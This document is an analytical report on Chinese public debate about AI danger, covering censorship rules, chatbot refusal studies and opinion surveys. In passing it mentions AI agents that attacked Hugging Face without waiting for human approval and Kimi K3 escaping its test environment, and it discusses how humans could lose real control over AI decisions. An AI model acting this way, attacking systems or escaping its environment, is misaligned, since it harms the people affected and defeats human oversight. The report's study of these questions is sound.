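Five arguments recur in this material. Nobody has counted how often people make each one, and some of the best versions come from self-media essays rather than discussion threads.

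### "It is science fiction"

Two contributors to the Zhihu thread called AI 2027 "semi-science fiction". There is a serious argument for that description, though it can also be a lazy dismissal. For a forecast of extinction to come true, AI has to automate programming, then research, then pass human intelligence, then develop the wrong goals, and finally defeat every attempt to stop it. If each of these five steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about 17 percent. Liu Wei added on his blog that electricity and training data might run short, and that many researchers and forecasters expected slower progress.

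One Zhihu user replied that Kokotajlo deserved a hearing because his earlier predictions had come true. This is a reasonable reply, since a good record is some evidence that a forecaster can judge such steps. The five-step argument also weakens as the early steps happen. By September 2026 the business commentary account Jinduan was describing AI that builds the next AI as routine in the industry. With two of the five steps complete, the same arithmetic gives 34 percent. Even the original 17 percent would be a terrible risk to take with everyone's lives.

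### "The warnings serve American interests"

Some Zhihu users suspected in April 2025 that Kokotajlo and his co-authors were trying to influence policy in Washington. The Global Times commentary on Amodei that The Straits Times reported came out well over a year later, so the users cannot have copied it, though they may have absorbed older official complaints about American efforts to hold China back.

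Jinduan makes the most detailed commercial case. As Huxiu summarises it, a slowdown would let Anthropic sell three things:

- Investors would get discipline, just as the company's growth was slowing.
- Rivals would get quotas, and with them a respectable reason to rein in a trillion-dollar spending race.
- Customers would get trust, because outside evaluators would work rather like a banking licence and help Anthropic win business in finance and medicine.

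Slower releases would also make it easier for other companies to build products on Anthropic's existing models. All of this could be true even if Amodei believes what he says about the danger.

The science writer Fang Shimin quotes a joke by the head of Hugging Face, who said that hearing AI people talk about danger was like hearing an air-conditioner salesman talk about global warming. The joke suggests a commercial motive, but that motive would not make the warnings false. The self-media account Guanchao (观潮) was more generous in a 17 September essay titled "Don't just ask whether AI will destroy humanity". It wrote that people who warn about AI and keep building it are neither liars nor hypocrites, because they are under pressures that do not let them stop.

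*AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, a DoNews column by She Zongming, accepts that AI is dangerous but attacks Amodei's right to lead. It borrows a plot from the novelist Jin Yong, in which fighters kill one another over a manual of deadly martial arts. A master, Wang Chongyang, wins the manual in a contest, seals it away and forbids his own pupils to study it. People accept this because they respect his skill and character, he makes no money from the manual, and every school trusts him as a judge. The column argues that Amodei falls far short of Wang. This objection would hold even if Amodei were right about the danger. But no company or government in the AI race would pass the same test, so applying it strictly would leave nobody to set limits.

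### "The real danger is who owns AI"

Liu Shengyu expects society to drift towards one of two extremes. He calls one communism, in which AI makes everyone much better off. He names the other after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. In it, a few companies control most resources and keep the best AI for a tiny minority, while everyone else makes do with weak models. The danger in his argument is AI that obeys the wrong people, and his remedy is to supply strong AI to everyone openly and cheaply. Hu Yiming had made a similar point on Zhihu when he warned against developing AGI behind closed doors.

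Mao and Shi-Kupfer quote a Zhihu user who argued in Marxist terms in 2019 that if machines did all the work, workers would have no wages to spend. The user concluded that capitalists would keep AI from becoming too capable, but that without capitalists, everyone could own the machines and wage labour would end. The prediction that capitalists would hold AI back looks wrong so far. Companies are racing to make AI more capable, because each gains by getting ahead even if all of them eventually run out of customers.

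The comments Zhang describes contain no real reply to Liu. The obvious reply is that sharing AI widely determines who benefits from it but doesn't make it obey anyone. If a model pursues the wrong goals, giving everybody a copy makes the problem worse.

### "Nobody can stop it"

Liu also writes that he keeps working on systems that will replace him because, if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies' models would end his career anyway. The Weibo account that retold AI 2027 made the same point about countries, saying that geopolitical pressure made it hard to slow down.

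This is quite correct for one engineer but much less convincing for a whole industry. If everyone keeps going only because the others do, an agreement to slow down could suit them all. The Guanchao essay replies more modestly that civilisation cannot return to a time before AI, but people can still argue about whether AI is developing too fast and whether to suspend a particular use.

Some users are calmer about AI. In 2014 one wrote on Zhihu that he was not afraid of it because what should come always comes. He thought flesh and blood were too fragile to survive across light years, so civilisation would probably have to move from carbon to silicon. Liu Cixin said something similar to People's Daily 12 years later. But a civilisation of machines might survive without keeping anything that people now value about their own.

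Other users who see AI as inevitable offer career advice. The most common recommendation in the Zhihu posts that Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied was to adapt. In 2020, one user quoted Sun Tzu on knowing your enemy and suggested that readers learn some programming. In 2026, Liu, who specialises in highly optimised code, expected to end up directing AI agents as a kind of "mecha pilot".

### "People will stay in charge"

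About a third of the Zhihu posts in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample were neutral about AI, mostly because the users who wrote them believed that people can decide how it develops. Users who knew the technology often distinguished today's limited systems from a future "strong" AI. The belief in human control is reasonable for today's AI, which has only the powers that people give it. In a hospital or a bank, a person can still make the final decision.

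Guanchao's essayist argues that having the last word does not guarantee control. If an AI system defines the problem, selects the information, draws up the options and ranks the risks, it has already made the decision by the time a person clicks "approve". Real control, in the essayist's view, means being able to ask why the system put the question that way, add an option it left out, refuse, or make it start again. The essayist thinks that people lose the ability to refuse first, and that this loss is the hardest to notice.

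The essayist also rejects the comforting habit of defining people by what AI cannot yet do, because each new model can do more. The essayist argues instead that people differ from AI because they live with the consequences, as a patient does after a failed operation.

This essay is one of the most thoughtful pieces from that month, and it improves on the slogan about human control. It criticizes both sides of the debate for treating AI as an outsider, either an untamed fine horse or a beast that may break its chains. It also argues that extinction warnings give too much weight to a dramatic break. But it assumes that a system will stop when a person refuses, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait for human approval.

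### Whose voices these are

Researchers who collect posts later cannot see those that users or platforms have already deleted, or those that people decided not to write. In a rare visible case of self-censorship, Liu stops describing the communist future after one sentence because, he says, he worries the rest would not get past the censors.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer note that both hired commentators, who are rumoured to earn half a yuan per post, and public intellectuals take part in covert efforts to guide opinion. Companies also join the discussion, usually under their own names. Tencent's research institute was among the most active Chinese institutions on both WeChat and Zhihu. There is no good estimate of how many posts about AI danger come from paid accounts.

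AI also writes some of the posts about AI danger. On 6 December 2026, an account called 数码评审团 published an article on Sina Finance asking whether superintelligence would turn against humanity. The article explains the problem of mismatched goals better than many people do, and ends with a note that AI generated the text from public information. A researcher who missed the note would count the article as the opinion of a worried citizen, and many accounts have reasons to leave such notes out.

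The people who post are an unusual group, especially on Zhihu. In one analysis that Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite, 53 percent of its users were male and 33 percent female, with the rest unknown. A few enthusiasts can also account for much of a large sample. The 145,219 posts about ChatGPT came from 49,358 users, about three each, while Lai and colleagues could not reliably tell how many people wrote the posts in their sample. Most readers post nothing, and the Zhihu thread on AI 2027 had more than 4,000 views for every answer.

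## Censorship and content rules

The Chinese government leaves most censorship of online posts to companies, a system that Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, call delegated enforcement. Platforms monitor and remove content, and the CAC can fine them or shut them down if they do it badly. A platform has good reason to delete when in doubt, because deleting too much annoys its users but deleting too little risks its business.

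### From registration to account bans

Platforms must verify users' identities when they open an account, usually through a mobile number registered to an identity card. Other users may see only a nickname, but the police can find out who is behind it. Since late 2023, the main platforms have also displayed the real names of many self-media owners with more than 500,000 followers.

Software then checks what the user writes. It once relied mainly on lists of keywords, but large platforms now use AI that scans text, pictures and video. It can act on private messages too. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives an example from September 2025. After a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150, a WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the user's computer but disappeared from the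 user's phone and never reached the colleague.

The filters also block harmless or even loyal content. HRIC (2026), the monthly digital report of the group Human Rights in China, describes a WeChat blogger who could find no logic in which comments the software rejected. In July 2026 Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's anniversary. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, explains that filters also miss some content because when people avoid a subject or use puns to discuss it, the software has fewer plain examples to learn from.

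Human reviewers handle the doubtful cases. China Media Project (2019) reported that an industry association told video companies to employ at least one reviewer for every 1,000 new videos a day. A reviewer with that workload has little time to decide whether an essay on superintelligence is indirectly about the Party.

A post can pass these checks and still reach almost nobody. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms tell platforms to fill prominent places, including trending lists, with content that fits "mainstream values". In September 2025 the CAC penalised three popular platforms for neglecting their content, according to The Standard's *China says combating malicious content in two month social media crackdown*. One was Weibo, whose trending list had carried too much celebrity gossip. Outsiders find this kind of control hard to detect because the post stays online, though they can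 occasionally spot it from engagement figures. When England beat France 6–4 at the 2026 World Cup, the score recalled 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen massacre. HRIC found that a CCTV News video about the match had 197,000 likes on Douyin but only 80 comments.

Platforms can also delete posts after publication and punish the accounts that posted them. *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (Global Voices, 2025) describes a campaign against pessimism in autumn 2025, during which some large accounts lost their pages on several platforms at once. Account holders who live on advertising also lose their income when this happens.

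### Rules for what AI produces

China's AI content rules mostly concern what AI systems produce and recommend. They do not ban saying that AI is dangerous. The law firm Han Kun lists the main rules in a guide for companies.

| Rules | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms; let users turn off personalised feeds |
| "Deep synthesis", meaning AI-made text, voices, images and virtual people | January 2023 | Register the technology; keep synthetic content from passing as real |
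| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Uphold "core socialist values"; pass a security assessment before launch |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Put visible or embedded labels on AI-made text, images, audio and video |

The security assessment applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers any popular chatbot. The measures also ban content that incites "subversion of national sovereignty" or harms "the nation's image". These bans do not cover a warning that AI could kill everyone, but an AI-written article blaming the Party for that danger might violate both. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia.

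Labelling took years to become a serious requirement. Sheehan traces it to a 2021 regulation that officials hardly enforced, followed by several more precise rules and standards. Platforms have also added their own limits. *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside* (Zheng, 2026) reports that in April 2026 WeChat banned posts that automated programs produce without any human creative input.

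### The CAC's campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC enforces these rules partly through "Clear and Bright" (清朗) campaigns, in which local offices and platforms focus on one problem for a few months and then publish totals.

| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts punished | AI products, sites or apps dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse, April to June 2025 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 | Over 3,500 |
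| Unlabelled AI content, reported February 2026 | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | – |
| AI misuse 2026, first phase | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
| AI misuse 2026, second phase, to 2 September | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 |

The first row comes from Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) and the second from TechNode (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the campaign's total as 5.61 million items removed, but 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) shows that the first phase alone removed more than 6 million. The two phases together removed about 11.6 million. This is far more than in 2025, but the increase could come from stricter enforcement, a wider definition of misuse or more AI-made content.

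The 2025 and 2026 campaigns both targeted fake faces and voices. The 2026 campaign also targeted "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic and harmful values, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Officials also used the campaigns to tighten political control of the models. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of the 2025 campaign, in which companies including 360 improved their systems for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, officials checked whether companies had registered their models and could review output properly, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026).

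The CAC's notice of 2 September describes seven kinds of punished conduct:

1. Vulgar AI remakes of classics such as *Journey to the West*.
2. False information, including invented disasters and rescue scenes.
3. Imitations of public figures.
4. Violent, vulgar or frightening images.
5. Content that harms children.
6. Software that runs fake accounts and writes their comments.
7. Apps and AI agents with obscene material.

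None of the examples shows the CAC punishing a user for warning about AI. The examples are only a selection, but regulators choose them to teach people what to avoid, so they would probably have included such a case if these warnings were banned. An AI-made clip of robots attacking a crowd could still fall under the second or fourth heading, though a written essay with the same message would not.

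### Which posts censors removed in 2013

The best experiment on Chinese censorship is King, Pan and Roberts's *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They had already studied more than 11 million posts and concluded that Chinese people are "individually free but collectively in chains" (quoted in Harvard Magazine, *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*). But that study could not include posts that filters had blocked before publication, so they began writing posts themselves.

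Between April and July 2013 their team opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts. Chinese speakers wrote every post by hand, in 100 to 200 characters, and imitated what real users were saying that week. Some posts supported the government and others criticised it. Some were about events involving protest or organised crowds, and others were about ordinary political news, such as a corruption policy or fines for driving through yellow lights. Each account submitted one supportive and one critical post, about different events, and the team randomly chose which of the two was about a protest or organised crowd. The team then checked which posts survived, using computers inside and outside China.

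Posts about the four protest-related events were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other news. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made almost no difference. One event was a protest in the village of Panxu, where residents said officials had paid too little for farmland taken for a golf course. Posts praising the officials' handling of the protest were about as likely to disappear as posts attacking it. A post only had to discuss such an event to be at risk, although people often summarise the result as a ban on calls to action.

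This pattern came from human censors, who usually made their decisions within about a day. The automatic filters contributed little to it because they relied on keywords that supporters and critics both used. If anything, they caught slightly more praise than criticism. The filters operated on 66 of the 100 sites and held back 40 percent of all the posts, and 63 percent of those never appeared.

King and colleagues also set up a small website in China, closed to the public, and asked the company that supplied the software how to keep the site legal. The company's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this ratio, the researchers estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting those in government.

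### Why criticism looks less safe now

The last round of the experiment ended on 4 July 2013, a few weeks before police detained Charles Xue, an investor with millions of Weibo followers, in a crackdown on outspoken commentators. Several later cases fit the theory badly. Censors suppressed jokes about Xi living to 150, although nobody was protesting at the time. In July 2026, according to HRIC, platforms removed all mention of a light aircraft that had hit Beijing's tallest building, and deleted posts asking why a dam in Guangxi had failed a year after an expensive safety upgrade.

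The theory no longer predicts which posts censors will delete if every embarrassing disaster counts as a possible cause of protest. The later cases are also imperfect evidence, because people record deletions more often than they record posts that were left alone. At least one critical essay about the dam was not deleted. Protest is most likely still the riskiest subject, and criticism has probably become riskier than it was in 2013, but nobody has repeated the experiment to measure by how much.

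Censors have also begun to target negative sentiment. The CAC campaign of autumn 2025 targeted "negative outlooks on life such as world-weariness" and, according to Index on Censorship, content that spreads panic. In February 2026, a month-long campaign targeted both AI misuse and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments", according to *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026).

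These campaigns may matter more than any AI rule to people who write about AI danger. An essay arguing that humanity has a few years left is gloomy even if it is sincere, and a hurried reviewer could easily treat it as panic. The official press has made a similar request in softer terms. Sheehan describes a Science and Technology Daily commentary headlined "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable", published in early 2026 during the craze for an AI agent called OpenClaw. It asked platforms to stop telling people that they would be left behind if they did not use AI, a request that isn't binding but that a platform manager would be unwise to ignore.

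### AI topics that get through and those that don't

| How much appears | Topic | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed freely | Employers who replace workers with AI | Zhihu users complained that the penalties were too weak |
| Discussed with omissions | The AI race between China and the United States | Most retellings of AI 2027 cut nearly all of the China story |
| Rarely seen | Organised resistance to AI | A rumoured strike against robotaxis left no trace online |

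ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reports that after a Beijing ruling in favour of a dismissed map-data worker, many Zhihu users saw the case as another company trying to avoid severance pay. They thought employers had little to fear because most workers would never go to arbitration. These comments criticised Chinese law as well as companies, and they stayed online. People argued just as openly about the robotaxis in Wuhan.

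Sheehan heard a rumour of a strike, also in Wuhan, in which taxi drivers paralysed Baidu's service by repeatedly hailing its cars and cancelling at the last minute, but could find no mention of it online. The strike may never have happened, or censors may have removed every post about it, although Sheehan notes that they are seldom so thorough. If it did happen, King and colleagues would expect censors to remove posts about it while allowing the open argument about jobs, because the strike was collective action and not just criticism by individual drivers.

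It is less clear whether criticism of Chinese AI companies is allowed. A Chinese business newspaper covered Kimi K3's escape from its test environment in detail, so at least professional journalists can discuss the subject. But in 2026 the CAC ran a two-month campaign against "malicious hyping" of information about companies (Central Cyberspace Administration, *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright*, 2026). An individual who calls a Chinese model dangerous and gets a detail wrong has less protection than a newspaper.

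The military is off limits for a different reason. In June 2026 the CAC punished accounts that had used AI to invent stories about the armed forces. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the regulator accused them of damaging the military's image as well as misleading the public. Anyone writing about Chinese autonomous weapons, even accurately, would have to consider the risk of being accused of damaging that image.

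### Chatbots as a further filter

People increasingly ask chatbots questions instead of searching for posts, and Chinese chatbots are subject to the 2023 measures. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set in 100 separate conversations with each model. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed on social media.

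| Model, asked in Chinese | Year tested | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama and GPT models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% |

The paper does not identify the DeepSeek version. The journal received it in February 2025, so the figure probably describes an earlier model than R1-0528, the update DeepSeek released that May.

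The models also give false or incomplete answers, which users are less likely to notice than refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

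The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap on the more sensitive ones. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than switching to a foreign model did. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. These results are consistent with companies blocking answers to satisfy regulators, though Pan and Xu warn that their comparison cannot prove the cause.

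Newer models still refuse political questions. When HRIC tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model would not assess Xi or the Party or explain what happened on 4 June 1989, and it suggested changing the subject. It did assess Donald Trump, directly and in detail. HRIC asked only a handful of questions and did not measure a refusal rate, so the test does not show whether K3 refuses more or less often than DeepSeek did.

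Foreign models are only a partial way around the filter. China blocks many of them, and some were trained on Chinese state media text, according to research described by Fortune (2026). The research does not show that Beijing put the text there on purpose. In another study that HRIC cites, Meta's Oversight Board asked ten leading models to write political criticism. They turned down 34 percent of the requests when the target was a country that restricts speech, but only 14 percent when it was a freer one.

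None of these tests included questions about AI danger. Judging by the topics the models avoid, a Chinese chatbot would probably discuss human extinction from AI readily but evade questions about how the Party uses AI to watch people. This would be easy to test, since it requires only a list of questions and no accounts on Chinese platforms.

### Is AI extinction a forbidden subject?

There is strong evidence that AI risk is not a forbidden subject. People's Daily, Guancha and Qiushi have all carried warnings about superintelligence or human survival, and Zhihu users argued about AI 2027 at length. Arcesati and Creemers also found scholars close to the state discussing AI's risks openly well before these warnings and arguments appeared. Editors do not give forbidden subjects, such as the 1989 massacre, this kind of coverage.

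Permission to discuss extinction probably does not extend to organising protests about it. If a user in Hangzhou invited others to stand outside DeepSeek's office and demand a pause, the 2013 results suggest that censors would remove the invitation, along with any post praising the police for breaking up the crowd. The same user could probably write about a protest at an American laboratory, because King and colleagues found that posts about collective action outside mainland China stayed up. Chinese readers can therefore read about fears of extinction without seeing anyone in China organise around them.

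Leaked censorship orders are a poor guide to what is forbidden on this subject. China Digital Times, which collects them, warns that officials sometimes give orders by word of mouth, so the published wording may be inexact, and that some orders apply only to one place or industry. Freedom House found that leaks had become much rarer by 2017. One large recent batch, 718 orders to the video company LeTV, covers 2017 to 2020, before most Chinese users had any reason to discuss AI extinction. The lack of a known order against discussing AI risk therefore adds little to the evidence from what editors have printed.

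It is even harder to explain why a particular post is missing. An official may have ordered its removal, a user may have decided not to write it, or nobody may have cared enough to write it. Researchers can sometimes see a deletion because the platform leaves a notice where the post used to be, but a post that was never written leaves no trace. Vague rules make self-censorship more likely, and King and colleagues suggest that vagueness can itself be a means of control because people are more cautious when they do not know exactly what is banned.

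View counts for posts that stay online provide a little evidence. The Bilibili walkthrough of AI 2027, for example, stayed online but drew hardly any viewers, either because few people were interested or because the site showed it to few people. Only Bilibili could check which. Researchers could measure what platforms remove by repeating the 2013 experiment with posts about extinction, lost jobs and an imaginary protest against an AI company. They would have to ask people privately to learn what they don't post.

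## What surveys show about public belief

Surveys include people who never post about AI. Most Chinese respondents expect AI to do more good than harm, which is also the main message in state media, but about half fear for their jobs. Researchers have seldom asked them about humans losing control of AI. The most detailed answers come from students at two elite universities in 2024.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

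From 18 to 20 April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua. They recruited through "Treehole" (树洞), online forums that only current students can enter, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. They took several questions from American polls so they could compare the answers. The table paraphrases the claims. The remaining students were neutral or unsure.

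| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the US | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% |
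| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |

The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction and put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk got the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance, so the extinction ranking does not mean they were indifferent. American adults who answered a nearly identical question about extinction also put AI last, so the ranking is little evidence of a view particular to China.

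More than a third of the students supported a pause, which state outlets rarely endorse. Surveillance ranked first, which is striking because criticising state surveillance in public is risky. Students may speak more freely in a survey than in an online post, although the question was not specifically about state surveillance.

The 85 percent support for regulation is harder to interpret. One of the researchers knew of no survey showing how often Chinese respondents say the government should regulate things in general, and thought the question might be "a bit of a taboo". If nearly everyone says yes to regulating anything, the figure is weak evidence of what they think about AI. These students are also far from typical, and they answered before DeepSeek released R1 and before the accidents of 2026.

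### Benefits, safeguards and trust in government

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes Chinese results from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Respondents could agree or disagree that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". According to Asterisk, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. The Chinese share had risen by nine points since 2022.

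In the other large survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, the Chinese figure was 69 percent. The survey covered more than 48,000 people from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The figure may be lower than Ipsos's partly because of the question format. Ipsos used a statement favourable to AI, and people tend to agree with a statement that an interviewer puts to them, whatever it says.

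KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that Chinese respondents were both optimistic and worried about AI. Only 10 percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but 67 percent were concerned about negative outcomes. Eighty-six percent wanted laws and action against AI-made misinformation, which fits the heavy news coverage of deepfakes. Fifty-eight percent were concerned about AI manipulating elections, which is odd because China has no competitive national elections. They may have been thinking of other countries or agreeing out of habit.

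Neither survey appears to have a published figure for China on loss of control. The 67 percent figure cannot be used instead, because "negative outcomes" could mean anything from a wrong answer to a catastrophe. Older surveys of urban residents by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences found growing concern about AI's negative effects between 2019 and 2023, but "negative effects" is similarly broad.

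Stanford HAI's chart of an Ipsos survey on whether people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly also has no figure for China. Singapore had the highest share, at 81 percent, and the United States the lowest, at 31 percent. Stanford HAI does report a Pew survey in which a median of 27 percent across 25 other countries trusted China to regulate AI effectively, but that figure does not measure what Chinese people think of their government.

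KPMG found that 69 percent of Chinese respondents considered current safeguards sufficient. Only 49 percent were aware of any AI regulations or policies in China, so at least 20 percent considered the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any rules. They may trust the government in general, trust the companies, or not have had a bad experience.

### Fear for jobs

There are more surveys on jobs, and their results vary widely. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) gives the exact wording of its question. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* summarise three other surveys without giving the full wording.

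| Survey | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, June 2025 | 1,000 online adults | "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job" | 47% |
| Cheung Kong business school, 2025 (The Star) | About 11,800 working professionals | Might face unemployment because of AI within three years | 85.5% |
| People's Daily, 2025 (ChinaTalk) | Young people | Worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology" | 71.6% |
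| Tencent Research Institute, September 2025 (ChinaTalk) | More than 3,000 internet users | Worried that AI would devalue their professional skills | Nearly 80% |

The first two results differ by almost 40 points but don't necessarily conflict. One question was about fear of job loss and the other about whether it might happen, and people can think it possible without fearing it. Professionals also do more of the desk work that current AI can take over. The People's Daily item combines two worries, so someone worried about finding a good job who had never thought about AI could have agreed with it.

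S&P Global's figure is the best one for comparing countries, because people in all four countries responded to the same statement. In the United States 45 percent agreed, compared with 67 percent in South Korea and 68 percent in India. Chinese respondents were about as afraid for their jobs as Americans but far more positive about AI overall, so confidence about keeping their jobs probably doesn't explain their optimism.

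The findings on age are mixed. S&P Global found the most fear among Chinese respondents aged 55 and over, 55 percent of whom agreed, compared with 35 percent of older Americans. Tencent's researchers found more anxiety about work among the young. The older Chinese respondents may be warier because they lived through the 1990s, when more than 24 million state-sector workers lost their jobs. But many women in China have retired by 55, so it is unclear what job they had in mind. The age groups are also small. If 150 of the 1,000 respondents were 55 or over, the margin of error for that group would be about 8 points, compared with 3 for the whole sample.

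### Thirteen people on loss of control

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked about loss of control in a survey comparing 60 people from China with 52 from Germany. They recruited respondents by sending the survey to their own contacts and asking them to pass it on. A Chinese graduate student sent it to friends, colleagues and family. Most of the Chinese respondents had a university degree.

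Each person rated 15 statements picked at random from a list of 71, so on average only about 13 Chinese respondents rated each statement. For the statement that in ten years AI "can no longer be controlled by humans", the average risk rating was 7 among Chinese respondents and 70 among Germans, on a scale from −100 to +100.

With 13 people, one person moving from one end of the scale to the other changes the average by 15 points, so this is weak evidence of a dramatic difference between the two cultures. Other answers are strange. For example, the Chinese respondents gave a positive benefit score of 29 to the statement that AI threatens their professional future.

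Brauner and colleagues advise caution about single statements and rely on averages across all 71, which show that the Chinese group was more positive about AI. This agrees with the larger surveys. But using many statements does not make up for a small sample of mostly educated people who knew one another. The study is a reasonable first try at a new method, but a poor basis for its closing conclusions about "the Chinese public".

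### Why the answers are so positive

Technology has improved people's lives within living memory, which may partly explain their optimism about AI. China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025, according to Asterisk. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing people of the same age in different regions. The economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, while the industrial northeast lost millions of jobs. If rising incomes produce optimism about AI, people who stayed in the northeast should be less optimistic.

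AI products are also useful. In the Ipsos survey, 78 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 percent worldwide. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89 percent of online adults in China had used AI tools in the past year. But some people use AI tools despite fearing them. Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing quoted in Fortune (2026), sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere, and says people who worry about being replaced are often eager to try AI-based business.

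Most survey questions cannot separate enthusiasm from the fear of being left behind that Asterisk describes. It would help to ask people whether they would still want AI if nobody else used it. It would also help to interview the same people before and after they start using a product, because optimism that appears only afterwards probably comes from the product. Acceptance and fear are also worth measuring separately. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Chinese respondents accepted AI more readily than German respondents but showed no clear difference in fear.

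The samples probably exaggerate the optimism as well. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people, and a 20-country study that Brauner and colleagues cite found that younger and better-educated people view AI more favourably. The KPMG researchers say differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. That makes the comparison with the United States more credible, but no adjustment can show what people who are not online think. To find out, interviewers would have to ask the same questions at randomly chosen addresses, including rural ones.

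Respondents may also answer cautiously because they worry about who will see their answers, especially when a question concerns the government. But they do admit to some worries. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports that 76.3 percent of 8,000 people surveyed by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. If people will tell CCTV that, they can probably be honest about chatbots and jobs, but trust in the government's handling of AI is a more sensitive subject.

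A list experiment can measure how many people conceal a sensitive opinion. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one group four harmless statements. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I do not trust the government to control AI". People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single one. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10 percent admit this when asked directly, most people who hold the view are too cautious to say so. The method needs large samples because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation.

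Measuring public belief about loss of control also takes more than one question. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Report 2026* (2026) describes an index that combines five questions about the seriousness of each risk, using samples of about 1,000 people per country, including China. A similar set of questions about AI escaping human control could separate people who think it would be terrible but unlikely from those who expect it and aren't worried.

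### Does state media shape these views?

The most relevant study, by Cui and Wu (2019), surveyed people in China about how often they used media and how they saw AI's risks and benefits. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, people who used more media saw more benefits in AI, but not more or less risk. The link with benefits was weaker among people for whom AI was personally important. The summary does not include the strength of the link.

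Positive coverage could explain this by making people optimistic, but people who already like technology may also seek out more news about it. A survey at a single point in time cannot show which came first. The study also predates ChatGPT, and it measured general media use rather than reading People's Daily or watching CCTV.

The public can also influence the media. According to ChinaTalk, Xinhua once compared people who feared driverless cars to sock knitters smashing a knitting machine. As drivers' frustration persisted, state-affiliated outlets increasingly treated the fear of automation as a legitimate problem. If a survey taken after that change found that readers and outlets agreed, the reason could be that the outlets had moved towards their readers' view.

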